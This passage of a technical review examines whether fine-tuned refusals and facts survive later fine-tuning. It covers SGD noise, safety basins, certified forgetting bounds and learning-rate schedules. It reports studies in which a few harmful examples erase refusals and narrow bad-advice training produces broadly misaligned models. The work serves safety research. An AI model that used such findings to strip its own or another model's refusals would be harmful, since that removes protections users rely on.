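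Mori and colleagues varied the loss ratio, which does separate the two. They trained a network with ten hidden units to tell even from odd handwritten digits until its loss levelled off at about 0.035, then timed how long further training took to push the loss above various multiples of that value. The times followed a power law with roughly the predicted exponent once they set n to 9. However, no run crossed a barrier, so the test shows only how noise drives the weights up the side of a valley.

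*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that started in the basin of a poor solution, stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly escaped to a better solution. A model that started outside any such basin learned the better solution quickly. All these runs used the same learning rate and batch size, so they don't show how the delay depends on temperature.

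There is even less evidence for language models. Farid's review concludes that nobody has measured which of these laws holds in pretraining. He did confirm an exponential law for GPT-2's escape from loops in which it repeats a phrase, but there the randomness comes from sampling text while the weights stay fixed. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes a rate law for abrupt changes in language models, based on nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to form in a cooled liquid.

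### Safety basins under random perturbation

An escape formula is useful for forecasting only if a barrier separates the model that refuses from the model that does not. The main evidence that fine-tuned behaviours sit in basins comes from experiments that randomly perturb the weights.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers drew a random direction, scaled it to match the size of each layer's weights, and moved the model along it by up to half that size either way. At each point they counted refusals to 80 harmful requests. Refusals stayed at their original level for some distance, then dropped abruptly. The researchers called the safe region a safety basin. Their VISAGE score averages safety over the whole range of perturbations, out of a maximum of 100. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5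 scored 73.

Chen and colleagues later found similar basins in newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral's was smaller. They tested many directions in Qwen2.5-7B and concluded, with 99% confidence, that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight leaves refusals intact in over 90% of all directions. They also found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding, whereas Peng and colleagues had found that scores on knowledge tests decline gradually and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

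Chen and colleagues saw basins only when they scored each answer as right or wrong. When they measured the probabilities of answers instead, the landscape was smooth. Under greedy decoding, a steadily shrinking margin would produce this pattern, so the step at the edge of the basin doesn't show that the loss rises there. Chen and colleagues object that models inside the basin often word their answers differently and still get them right. This shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on one wording, but it isn't evidence of a barrier.

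The system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's request, also changes the basin. Removing it cut the VISAGE score of an older Mistral model from 74 to 21. The loss on a user's training data doesn't depend on which system prompt a tester uses afterwards, so a barrier in that loss can't explain this drop.

### Why surviving random movement is not enough

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their models on ten harmful examples for five epochs. The attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 85.2% for LLaMA2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna. They take LLaMA2's slightly lower final rate as evidence that VISAGE predicts the risk from fine-tuning, but this is weak support because it compares only two models, and both lost most of their refusals. Training LLaMA2 on a mix of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples left the rate at 0.2%, so the direction of the training matters.

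If a margin b changes linearly with d weights, moving the weights a distance r along the gradient of b changes b by r|∇b|. Moving them the same distance in a random direction changes b by only about r|∇b|/√d. For 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000. A model can therefore keep a fine-tuned behaviour after a large random movement and lose it after a far smaller one against the gradient.

Chen and colleagues' own guarantee runs into the same factor. They consider the refusal rate averaged over random noise of size σ in every weight. If this average is p before fine-tuning, then after any fine-tuning that moves the weights a distance r it is at least

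Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guaranteed rate falls to 61% at r = 0.003 and to 24% at r = 0.006. The random noise itself moves the weights a total distance of about 250, and in full fine-tuning the first step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves them about 0.8. The guarantee is therefore empty after a single step.

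Real fine-tuning directions fall between random directions and the worst case. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B towards those of an official version with further training, safety held up about as well as it did along random directions. The basin was narrower towards a version trained on Alpaca. When they moved the weights towards a version trained for ten steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics and coding ability survived.

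Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, found a similar contrast in Llama-2-7B. Safety survived large movements along the line from the unaligned model to the aligned one, but not along directions obtained from harmful fine-tuning. They attribute the loss of safety to movement at right angles to the alignment direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because a random direction in so many dimensions is also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and random directions were mostly harmless in the other two studies.

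Robustness to random noise may still help. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter model during pretraining, and it lost less of its ability when fine-tuned on Alpaca than models trained in other ways. That result concerns general abilities in a small model, not refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats a high VISAGE score as a sign that a repaired model will resist adaptation. The calculation above gives little reason to expect such resistance when the adaptation pushes directly against refusals.

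Random perturbation imitates gradient noise poorly because gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions. A developer who wants to know whether noise could carry a model out of its basin should perturb the weights with differences between real minibatch gradients.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Work on emergent misalignment compares the stability of two behaviours more directly. Emergent misalignment happens when training on harmful examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

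To get a model that was bad only at medicine, they had to penalise changes to its answers in other fields, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They compared narrow and general solutions using two sizes of LoRA and a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity.

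The general solution reached a lower training loss with smaller weight changes. Its loss also rose more slowly with added random noise at right angles to the trained weights. If the noise was scaled to each solution's size, as the formula suggests, the narrow solutions may have received larger perturbations, which could account for part of the difference.

Further training on medical advice without the penalty made the narrow models generally misaligned. This could have happened without an escape from a basin. The narrow solution was a minimum of the medical loss plus the penalty, so once the penalty was removed, the same weights may have been on a slope, where the average gradient would carry them to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow, so neither solution trapped the weights once the loss had changed.

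A reader asked whether a barrier separates the two solutions, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues left the question open. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates would help answer it, because a lower rate would delay an escape over a barrier far more than a slide along a path without one.

Two other studies provide indirect evidence. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved general alignment while keeping the training loss as low. If temperature determined which solution a run reached, some of these schedules might have produced the narrow one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. After correction for length, the models could still be misaligned and realigned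 easily and repeatedly, which gives no sign of a high barrier.

### When new data remove the barrier

A barrier that protected a behaviour during the developer's training may not exist in the loss a later user minimises. Take the double well again, and suppose the model refuses in the left valley and complies in the right one. New data that favour compliance with strength g change the loss to

L = (x² − 1)²/4 − gx.

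At g = 0 the barrier to the right is 0.25, which gives an exponential factor of about 270,000 at a temperature of 0.02. At g = 0.2 the barrier is 0.082, and the factor at the same temperature is about 60. Above g = 0.385 the left valley disappears, and the average gradient moves every run to the right even without noise. This example keeps the old loss. Ordinary fine-tuning drops the old data, so the old barrier can survive only if the new data happen to produce one in the same place.

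A sudden loss can occur without a barrier. At g = 0.4 and η = 0.01, a noise-free run that starts at x = −1 takes about 1,700 steps to reach x = 0. It spends about 1,400 of them within 0.2 of x = −0.58, where the slope is almost zero, and then speeds up. Farid calls such a slow passage the "ghost" of a valley that has just disappeared. A long plateau followed by a rapid collapse therefore does not by itself show that noise caused the collapse.

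Escape matters only if training settles in a valley of the new loss where the behaviour survives, and a barrier separates that valley from one where it doesn't. In most of the cases described so far, the model stopped refusing within a few dozen or a few hundred steps, while it was still learning the new data, so these cases don't fit this description. Even a model that has settled may not face a barrier. Xie and colleagues cite earlier findings that nearly flat paths connect the minima of deep networks, and their theory predicts almost no noise-driven movement along such paths.

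A developer can look for a barrier by computing the new training loss at points on the straight line between the original and the fine-tuned weights. If the loss falls all the way, there was a route without a barrier and Kramers' formula isn't needed. If the loss rises first, the run may still have gone around the barrier. The full-batch test described earlier would help show whether it did, because a run without gradient noise can't cross a barrier by chance.

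## Bounding the chance that one run erases a given behaviour

A developer may want an upper limit on the chance that a given fine-tuning run erases a behaviour. Su and Zhang's study of September 2026 comes closest to providing one, although it protects facts, not refusals. Other methods forecast forgetting without giving each fact a probability. Jin and Ren, in *Predicting Example Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, forecast which examples a model will forget. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong a LoRA update must be before it gives a layer a new dominant direction, which they link to forgetting. A rule based on these thresholds reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model they tested.

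### A martingale in place of an SDE

Su and Zhang count individual SGD steps and never pass to continuous time. Let mₜ be a fact's margin after t steps of a reference run. They approximate the margin in another run, with different batches, as

Yₜ = mₜ + η Σ qₜ,ₛ·ξₛ,

where the sum covers all steps s up to t. Here ξₛ is the noise in the update at step s, and qₜ,ₛ measures how much a small weight change at step s alters the margin at step t. The push from the new data is already part of mₜ, so only the sum is random.

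If the coefficients q did not depend on t, the sum would be a martingale, a process whose next value equals, on average, its present one. Tropp (2011) calls this the "status quo property" in *Freedman's Inequality for Matrix Martingales*. The random term of an SDE also adds up to a martingale when it has no average trend. Both models therefore separate an average path from accumulated noise, and both can give the chance that the margin reaches a threshold for the first time, called a first passage.

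An SDE replaces the noise in SGD with Brownian motion, which has no jumps. Su and Zhang keep the jumps and need only a limit on their size, so the noise can have any distribution within that limit and the learning rate need not be small. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) treats both cases together, with continuous paths as the limit in which the jumps shrink to zero.

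Counting steps also avoids an error in first-passage times. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) proves that SGD with Gaussian noise and its continuous version have the same mean exit time asymptotically. The two times can differ at a finite learning rate. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2019) found that the gap grew with the learning rate in simulations with heavy-tailed noise.

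### From probes to a bound

The distance a is the smallest gap between the margins recorded during the reference run and a threshold slightly above zero. If the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.1 during the run and the threshold is 0.1, then a is 1.0.

Finite-difference probes then estimate the coefficients q. Each probe shifts the weights slightly at one step, repeats the rest of the run, and divides the change in the margin by the size of the shift. The coefficients for the final step T, combined with the covariance of the gradient noise, give a predicted variance for the margin. Su and Zhang double this prediction as a safety factor and call the result V.

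Clipping also limits each update to length G₀, so its noise is never longer than 2G₀. One step can change the approximate margin by at most c = 2ηG₀r, where r is the length of the largest final-step coefficient.

The last quantity, R, accounts for coefficients that change during the run. It bounds how far the margin at any recorded step can differ from a calculation that uses only the final coefficients. The bound is conservative because it assumes that the noise at every step is as large as clipping allows and points in the worst direction.

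For the margin to reach the threshold, the noise must lower it by at least a′ = a − R. The chance that this happens at any recorded step up to T is at most

exp(−a′²/(2Tc²)) (Azuma)

exp(−a′²/(2(V + ca′/3))) (Freedman).

Azuma's bound uses only the largest possible jump, while Freedman's also uses the variance. Neither bound is informative if R is at least a. Su and Zhang call the Freedman bound "complete" when R is included and "simplified" when R is set to zero. They certify a fact if its bound is at most 5%.

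With the invented values a = 1, R = 0.2, c = 0.1, V = 0.04 and T = 40, a′ is 0.8 and the results are:

| Method | Chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| Azuma | at most 45% |
| Complete Freedman | at most 0.8% |
| Simplified Freedman | at most 0.1% |
| Brownian motion with the same a′ and V | 0.006% |

The complete Freedman bound certifies this fact, but Azuma's does not. If R were 0.7, the complete bound would rise to 41% and no longer certify the fact. The Brownian figure is far lower because it is an exact probability for a process without jumps, not a bound.

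These bounds apply to a run of fixed length. Howard and colleagues also prove bounds for runs of any length, which help when new data strengthen a behaviour. Suppose training raises the margin by 0.002 per step on average and the noise has a variance of 0.001 per step. A Brownian margin that starts 1 above the threshold then has a 1.8% chance of ever reaching it. With jumps of up to 0.1, the chance is at most 2.9%. This calculation assumes that the average increase stays at or above 0.002 per step for the whole run.

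### Results in 112 conditions

Su and Zhang trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA and SGD. Each condition combined a model, 64 protected facts, a learning rate and a seed. Some facts were synthetic ones they first taught the model, and others were facts from the public CounterFact dataset that the model had already learned in pretraining. They computed the bounds, then trained on new material in test runs, usually 32, which lasted 40 steps in most conditions and 80 steps in eight.

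They counted a bound as violated if the runs erased a certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. The percentages below refer to eligible facts, whose margins stayed positive in the reference run.

| Bound | Eligible facts certified | Conditions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Freedman | 81.0% | 14 |
| Freedman, computed separately for each recorded step | 74.5% | 5 |
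| Complete Freedman | 23.8% | 0 |
| Azuma | 17.3% | 0 |

Finding zero violations is only limited evidence that the bounds hold. With 32 runs and a correction for testing 64 facts, a fact with a bound of 5% counts as a violation only if at least eight runs erase it, so the test reliably detects a violation only when the true forgetting probability exceeds about 30%. The pooled results are stronger evidence. Across all conditions, no fact certified by the complete bound was forgotten in 34,256 chances, one per fact and run, whereas the bounds would have allowed about 131 losses. These chances are not independent tests, however, because facts in the same run can be lost together.

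Every fact that violated the simplified bound had R ≥ a. The first-order model failed badly on these facts, and their margins varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted standard deviation. Two of the earlier conditions still had violations after Su and Zhang multiplied the variance estimate by 128.

In the proof, R corrects for changing coefficients, but in practice a large R seems to be a sign that the linear approximation is about to fail. The bound computed separately for each step supports this reading. It uses the right coefficients at every step and so needs no R, yet it was violated in five conditions, again only on facts with R ≥ a.

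None of the 1,436 facts that met the condition R < a was forgotten in any run, so certifying facts on this condition alone would have covered 31% of eligible facts without a violation. The variance estimate was usually too low even for these facts, but the complete bound held because the facts it certified were far from the threshold. For 99% of those certified facts, a − R was more than three times the standard deviation measured across runs.

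The complete bound is so cautious that it rejects many facts that would have survived. More than half of the facts certified by the simplified bound had R ≥ a, and most of those survived every test run. R sums contributions from every step, so it will tend to grow with the length of the run, and the complete bound may certify few facts for a run of thousands of steps.

Su and Zhang noticed the role of R only after seeing the first results, then tested it in 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on only three facts, all with R ≥ a. These failures fit the pattern but are too few to establish it.

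### Why accurate probes did not give accurate forecasts

The response model had accurately predicted the effects of small weight changes, yet the five preregistered forecasts built on it failed, each in its own way:

- Forgetting probabilities, calculated with Gaussian noise, had a mean error of 6.0 percentage points against a limit of 5. All the errors were false alarms.
- Rotating injected noise without changing its overall strength should have changed the forgetting rate by 14.5 points. The measured difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 10.5.
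- A measure of how the coefficients drift had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.639. On new facts the correlation fell to 0.075.
- Runs with identical margins should have had the same distribution of futures, whatever their histories. They did not.
- A projection onto two directions predicted how far matched runs would diverge, but not in which direction.

The rotation experiment matters most for the SDE, because in Itô's formula only the noise along ∇b makes b fluctuate. The interval excludes the predicted effect of direction, though direction may still have some effect. The failure with matched margins is a problem for any equation that tracks only the margins.

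The likely cause is that Su and Zhang had checked the model only very close to the reference run. In Qwen3-0.6B, they validated it up to a weight change of 0.080, where the relative error was already 37%. Dividing the median margin of 0.71 by the median response of 0.50 gives a weight change of about 1.4, which is the source of the earlier figure of 18 times the validated distance. This figure is rough because it assumes the response stays linear that far. The noise in a 40-step run moves the weights by about 0.77, so every run leaves the validated region whether or not it forgets anything.

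Su and Zhang prove a non-identifiability theorem. Let p be the probability that a run leaves the validated region. Two training processes can behave identically inside the region but differ outside it, where one moves the margin across the threshold and the other moves it away from the threshold. Their forgetting probabilities differ by p, but measurements inside the region cannot distinguish them. Any forecast based on such measurements must therefore be wrong by at least p/2 for at least one of the two processes.

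The unavoidable worst-case error is 10 percentage points if 20% of runs leave the region and 50 points if all of them do. A developer could match the 50-point error by always forecasting 50%. The same limit applies to an SDE fitted near the starting weights, however accurate it is there. Real losses need not change outside the region in the way that produces this worst case. The complete bound's record suggests that they often don't when R is small, though the proof of the bound covers only the linear approximation.

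### A screen that failed on new starting states

Su and Zhang also looked for a way to certify more facts. For each fact certified by the simplified bound, they divided a by √V, then took the median of these ratios over the condition. They trusted the simplified bound if the median was at least 30 and used Azuma's bound otherwise. On the earlier conditions, this screen had no violations and certified 64% of eligible facts.

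It then failed in five of the 31 usable conditions of the main follow-up study, one more than the preregistered limit. The medians in those conditions lay between 32 and 56. In the worst case, a Qwen3-0.6B model with a median of 45, nine of the 31 certified facts violated their bounds. The median can be high even when a few facts have R ≥ a, so the developer has to check each fact separately.

The outcome also depends on the starting weights, which can differ even between models trained with the same settings. When Su and Zhang rebuilt one condition with the same code, data and type of GPU, the new model had a mean margin of 0.658 instead of 0.608, and the outcome changed. A certificate for one copy of a model therefore may not hold for another copy trained in the same way.

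### The cost of the probes, and Adam

The probes take as much computation as a median of 38 test runs for a 40-step run, and 68 for an 80-step run. The developer can instead test directly, by training copies of the model and checking what survives. If a fact survives all of 59 test runs, the developer can be 95% confident that its chance of being forgotten in one run is below 5%. At 80 steps, direct testing therefore takes less computation than the probes, and it needs no linear approximation.

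Probes have an advantage when the developer needs a much smaller bound on the probability, or a bound that covers many facts at once. Extending the 95% confidence to all 64 facts together takes 140 surviving runs, and showing that one fact's chance is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The probes require the same work in either case, but 32 test runs cannot verify a bound as small as 0.1% for a single fact. Su and Zhang suggest using probes when a developer will run the same update many times from the same starting weights, for example to adapt a shared model for many users.

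None of these results covers Adam. The coefficients q have a fixed meaning only if the response is proportional to the size of a probe's shift. Under SGD it nearly was throughout the run, since doubling the shift multiplied the response by 1.92 to 2.06. Under Adam this proportionality soon breaks down, so a developer who uses Adam has to rely on direct testing.

### Do results on facts carry over to refusals?

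The mathematics works for any smooth margin, including the log-odds of a refusal. How useful it would be depends on how much of the damage comes from noise. At the same settings, the number of forgetting events among Qwen3-0.6B's facts ranged from 0 to 233 across seeds, but the seeds changed the starting weights as well as the batches.

Refusals seem to vary less across seeds. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports attack success rates of 75.3% for Mistral-7B and 41.0% for a Llama model after training on a sequence of ordinary tasks, with standard deviations across three seeds of only 1.3 and 2.5 points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two ordinary datasets with five seeds each, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. The widest spread across seeds was from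 0.73 to 0.82, and randomness from sampling the answers to the 440 test requests could alone produce up to about half of it.

Cao and colleagues found larger differences between seeds, but these rarely changed whether refusals counted as kept or weakened. In 36 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, all three seeds fell on the same side of the 10-point cutoff. The reference run alone would probably have been enough to classify most of these cases. If the push brings the margin down to the threshold, a is zero or less and there is nothing left to certify. A bound on the noise would be most useful for the other four combinations, where the outcome depended on the seed.

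Part of this stability may come from averaging. A refusal rate combines hundreds of requests, so fluctuations that affect single requests largely cancel, while a shift shared by all of them remains. Whether a model refuses one particular request could be as unpredictable as whether it remembers one fact. Certifying every request is also demanding. If the developer adds up the separate bounds, they must average less than about 0.017% to keep the chance of losing any of 288 refusals below 5%.

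Facts and dispositions may also be less distinct than they look. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a drop in performance often reflects lost "task alignment" rather than lost knowledge. Some of the forgotten facts in Su and Zhang's runs may still have been in the weights, much as Cao and colleagues' models could still distinguish harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them. A direct test would be to compute a and R for refusal margins in the four combinations where the seeds disagreed, and check whether the model still refuses the requests with R < a in every run.

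## Comparing learning-rate schedules

Most of the estimates so far assume a constant learning rate. In practice a run usually raises the rate over a short warmup, holds it or lets it fall slowly, and finishes near zero. Two sums over the steps give a quick comparison of such schedules. Write ηₖ for the rate at step k. In the straight-line forecast, the push lowers a behavioural measure b by g Σηₖ, and noise typically moves it by σ√(Σηₖ²), where g is the overlap and σ the noise along ∇b, as before. Call Σηₖ the push sum and Σηₖ² the noise sum. Relative to a constant schedule with the same peak and length, they are:

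| Schedule | Push sum | Noise sum | Typical movement from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 10% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Linear decay to zero | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.61 |
| Exponential decay to 1/10,000 of the peak | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the earlier example, with η = 0.001, g = 0.02, σ = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the push over 10,000 steps at a constant rate uses up the whole margin on average, so half the runs end below zero. Linear decay halves the push to 0.1 and reduces the noise from 0.1 to 0.058. About 4% of runs then end below zero, compared with about 5% under cosine decay.

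That protection comes from moving the weights less. If the developer doubles the peak learning rate so that the new task gets the same total push, the noise rises to 0.115 with linear decay and 0.122 with cosine. A constant schedule has the smallest noise sum of any schedule with the same length and push sum.

The SDE shows where the two sums come from. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), time is the accumulated learning rate, which the paper calls intrinsic time. The equation becomes

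dX = −∇L dt + √η(t) Σ^(1/2) dW,

so the schedule drops out of the drift and remains only in the noise. Gradient flow therefore predicts that all schedules with the same push sum end at the same weights.

Such schedules differ only by effects of order η, which the first-order theorem is too coarse to predict. Perko (2023), in *Unlocking optimal batch size schedules using continuous-time control and perturbation theory*, proves the corresponding result that all batch-size schedules are equally good to first order. He also extends the second-order equation to learning rates and batch sizes that vary during a run. Under this extended equation, the best batch size at each step depends on the curvature along the rest of the path.

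### What decay does in steep and flat directions

Curvature matters because it erases old noise. Let Rₖ be the sum of the learning rates after step k. In a direction with curvature λ and constant noise σ, the variance at the end of the run is about

σ² Σ ηₖ² e^(−2λRₖ).

In a flat direction the exponential factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the noise sum. In a steep one, only the noise from the last few steps counts. With a peak of 0.01, σ = 0.25 and 10,000 steps, the typical distances from the centre are:

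| Curvature | Constant rate | Linear decay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0056 | 0.0009 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

In the steepest direction, the variance falls with the learning rate, staying close to ηₖσ²/(2λ) until the steps become too small to shrink it further, so decay removes fluctuations that were already there. In the flat direction, decay only slows further wandering, so a final decay won't repair a behaviour that movement in flat directions has damaged.

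Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues prove a matching result for the loss. On a strongly convex loss, SGD's excess loss late in training is at most proportional to the current learning rate, provided the rate goes to zero while its sum grows without limit. Both conditions matter. They tested the similar result for SignSGD using rates that fall as 1/(t + 1)^p, and the run with p = 3/2, where the sum is finite, stopped short of the minimum.

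### When the sums mislead

The push sum assumes a constant overlap g, but the overlap often changes during fine-tuning. Suppose it fades by a factor of e for every 5 units of intrinsic time because the model quickly learns the new data. A constant run of 100 units and a linearly decaying run of 50 then do almost the same damage. This is probably the usual case for refusals, which often weaken within the first few hundred steps, when a slowly decaying rate is still near its peak. The schedule matters more if the new loss bends the path towards sensitive directions. For example, damage that grows as t⁴ falls sixteenfold when the push sum halves.

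The push sum also leaves out weight decay. Weight decay of strength ρ multiplies a weight that nothing else moves by about e^(−ρΣηₖ) over a run. At ρ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003, 100,000 steps leave 5% of the weight under a constant schedule and 22% under linear decay. Weight decay also limits how far noise can move the weights. In the AdamW equation of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, the variance along a direction with curvature h settles at ησ/(2(h + ρσ)). In a flat direction it settles at η/(2ρ), as it does with a pull towards the starting weights, whereas the noise sum would keep growing. Settling takes tens of thousands of steps at these settings, so this limit matters far more in pretraining than in a short fine-tuning run.

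Neither sum describes escape over a barrier, which happens almost entirely while the learning rate is near its peak. Shi and colleagues give the escape rate as e^(−2H/η). If 2H/η is 5 at the peak and the escape risk is small, a run with linear decay has only about 13% of the risk of a run that stays at the peak rate.

### Mixing time

The same exponential determines the mixing time, which is how long a run takes to reach a distribution that no longer depends on its starting point. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised loss curve that levels off after about 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 10⁴⁷ steps at 0.001. On a bowl-shaped loss, the smaller rate would need only about 100 times as many steps as the larger one.

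The model explains why learning-rate decay helps. At a high learning rate, the loss levels off quickly, but at a higher value than it would at a low rate. The high-rate phase still leaves the weights concentrated in the same low-loss regions that a low rate favours, which makes it a good starting point for a low-rate phase.

If training mixed completely, the final weights would depend only on the new loss, and an old behaviour would survive only if that loss happened to favour it. Fine-tuned behaviours last partly because real runs stop long before they mix.

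### Rewarming and weight averaging

Rewarming means raising the learning rate again after it has decayed. If the linearly decayed run in the table continues for 1,000 steps at 0.01, the fluctuations along the direction with curvature 10 rise from 0.0009 back to 0.0056 within a few dozen steps. The typical distance along the flat direction grows from 0.14 to 0.16 over the full 1,000 steps. Rewarming restores the noise level and the speed of motion, but it doesn't return the weights to any earlier values.

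A refusal rate measured just after rewarming can therefore be misleading, because part of any drop may come from fluctuations in steep directions, which decaying the learning rate again would remove. A developer should compare checkpoints at the same learning rate, preferably after decaying it for both. Rewarming can also push the weights out of a sharp region, as fine-tuning at a higher rate can.

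Averaging the weights over a run has nearly the same effect as decay, and simple algebra shows why. If ĝₖ is the gradient at step k of n steps at a constant rate η, the average of all the weights along the way is about

θ₀ − Σ η(1 − k/n) ĝₖ,

because the update at step k is present in only a fraction 1 − k/n of them. These are exactly the step sizes of linear decay. The push and noise sums are again 1/2 and 1/3. Averaging only the last tenth of a run corresponds to decaying over the last tenth, which cancels most of the fluctuation in steep directions and leaves nearly all the wandering in flat ones.

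Averaging the weights doesn't match learning-rate decay exactly, because the averaged run computes its gradients at weights that are still fluctuating. But averaging lets the original run continue at its full learning rate, so a developer can test a copy that approximates the decayed model at any point.

### River valleys and functional scaling laws

Warmup-stable-decay schedules hold the rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only near the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains them with a loss shaped like a river valley, which is much like the two-weight valley but with a gentle slope along the floor. At a high rate, SGD bounces between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high, but it moves quickly along the river. The loss falls sharply during decay mainly because lowering the rate stops the bouncing, and most of the movement along the river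 has already happened by then. If an old behaviour depends on position along the river, it may have changed long before the change is visible in the loss curve.

Li, Chen and colleagues turned this kind of account into a formula for the whole loss curve. They study a linear model with many features, whose curvatures fall off as j^(−β) for the j-th feature. Up to constant factors, the excess loss at intrinsic time t is a limit set by the model's size plus

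e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z)[e(z) + ν²] γ(z) dz.

Here e(t) = (1 + t)^(−s) is the error that remains without gradient noise, s measures how easy the task is for the model, ν² is the noise in the labels, and γ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The function K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2 − 1/β)), called the forgetting kernel, gives the remaining effect of noise added t units earlier. This effect decays exponentially in each direction, but the combined decay across steep and flat directions follows a power law. With β = 4, noise from 99 units ago has about a three-thousandth of the effect of new noise.

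Warmup-stable-decay ranks first under the formula, exponential decay second and a constant rate last. A constant rate leaves a permanent error proportional to η/B. Exponential decay removes this error but has the small push sum shown in the first table. A long stable phase followed by decay avoids most of the error and most of the reduction in the push sum.

Simulations of the linear model agreed closely with the predicted curves, even for a cyclic schedule that repeatedly raises the learning rate again. Li, Chen and colleagues then fitted the formula to language models with 0.4 and 1 billion parameters, using one schedule that cuts the rate in two steps. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss curves for cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules. They also used a fitted formula to search for the best schedule for a 1-billion-parameter model. The schedule they found had a long stable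 phase, decayed to far below the usual tenth of the peak rate, and gave a lower final loss than the three standard schedules they tried.

The kernel describes how the effect of noise on the training loss decays, which is different from how a model forgets a behaviour. A direction j with curvature λⱼ contributes λⱼ²e^(−2λⱼt) to the loss. One factor of λⱼ comes from the loss and the other from gradient noise proportional to curvature. For a behaviour with Fisher entry Fⱼ, the corresponding term is Fⱼλⱼe^(−2λⱼt). If the curvature is 0.001 and the Fisher entry is 4, the behaviour term is 4,000 times the loss term, so a good fit to the loss curve provides very little information about such a direction.

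### Does decay or long pretraining make a model easier to alter?

A schedule also affects how later training changes the finished model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. After the same instruction training, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on science questions. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

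The later checkpoints also had lower learning rates, so these results can't separate the effect of longer training from that of learning-rate decay. Springer, Goyal and colleagues therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate decaying to zero in every run. Longer pretraining still made the models more sensitive, both to fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate and to random noise in the weights. But with a cosine schedule, a longer run also spends more steps at each low rate, so decay could still be part of the cause.

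*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes overtraining to learning-rate decay rather than to the number of tokens alone, but includes the caveat that its evidence does not establish causation. It estimates sharpness as the change in a model's predictions when random noise is added to its weights. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, two models pretrained with warmup-stable-decay schedules, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

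A cleaner comparison holds the number of tokens fixed. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, training 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting pretraining text. A higher peak rate also helped, even when it made the original model worse.

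They explain forgetting as roughly ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. In their tests, this formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining or fine-tuning at high learning rates. Higher peak learning rates did lower the curvature along the actual fine-tuning updates, as the explanation requires.

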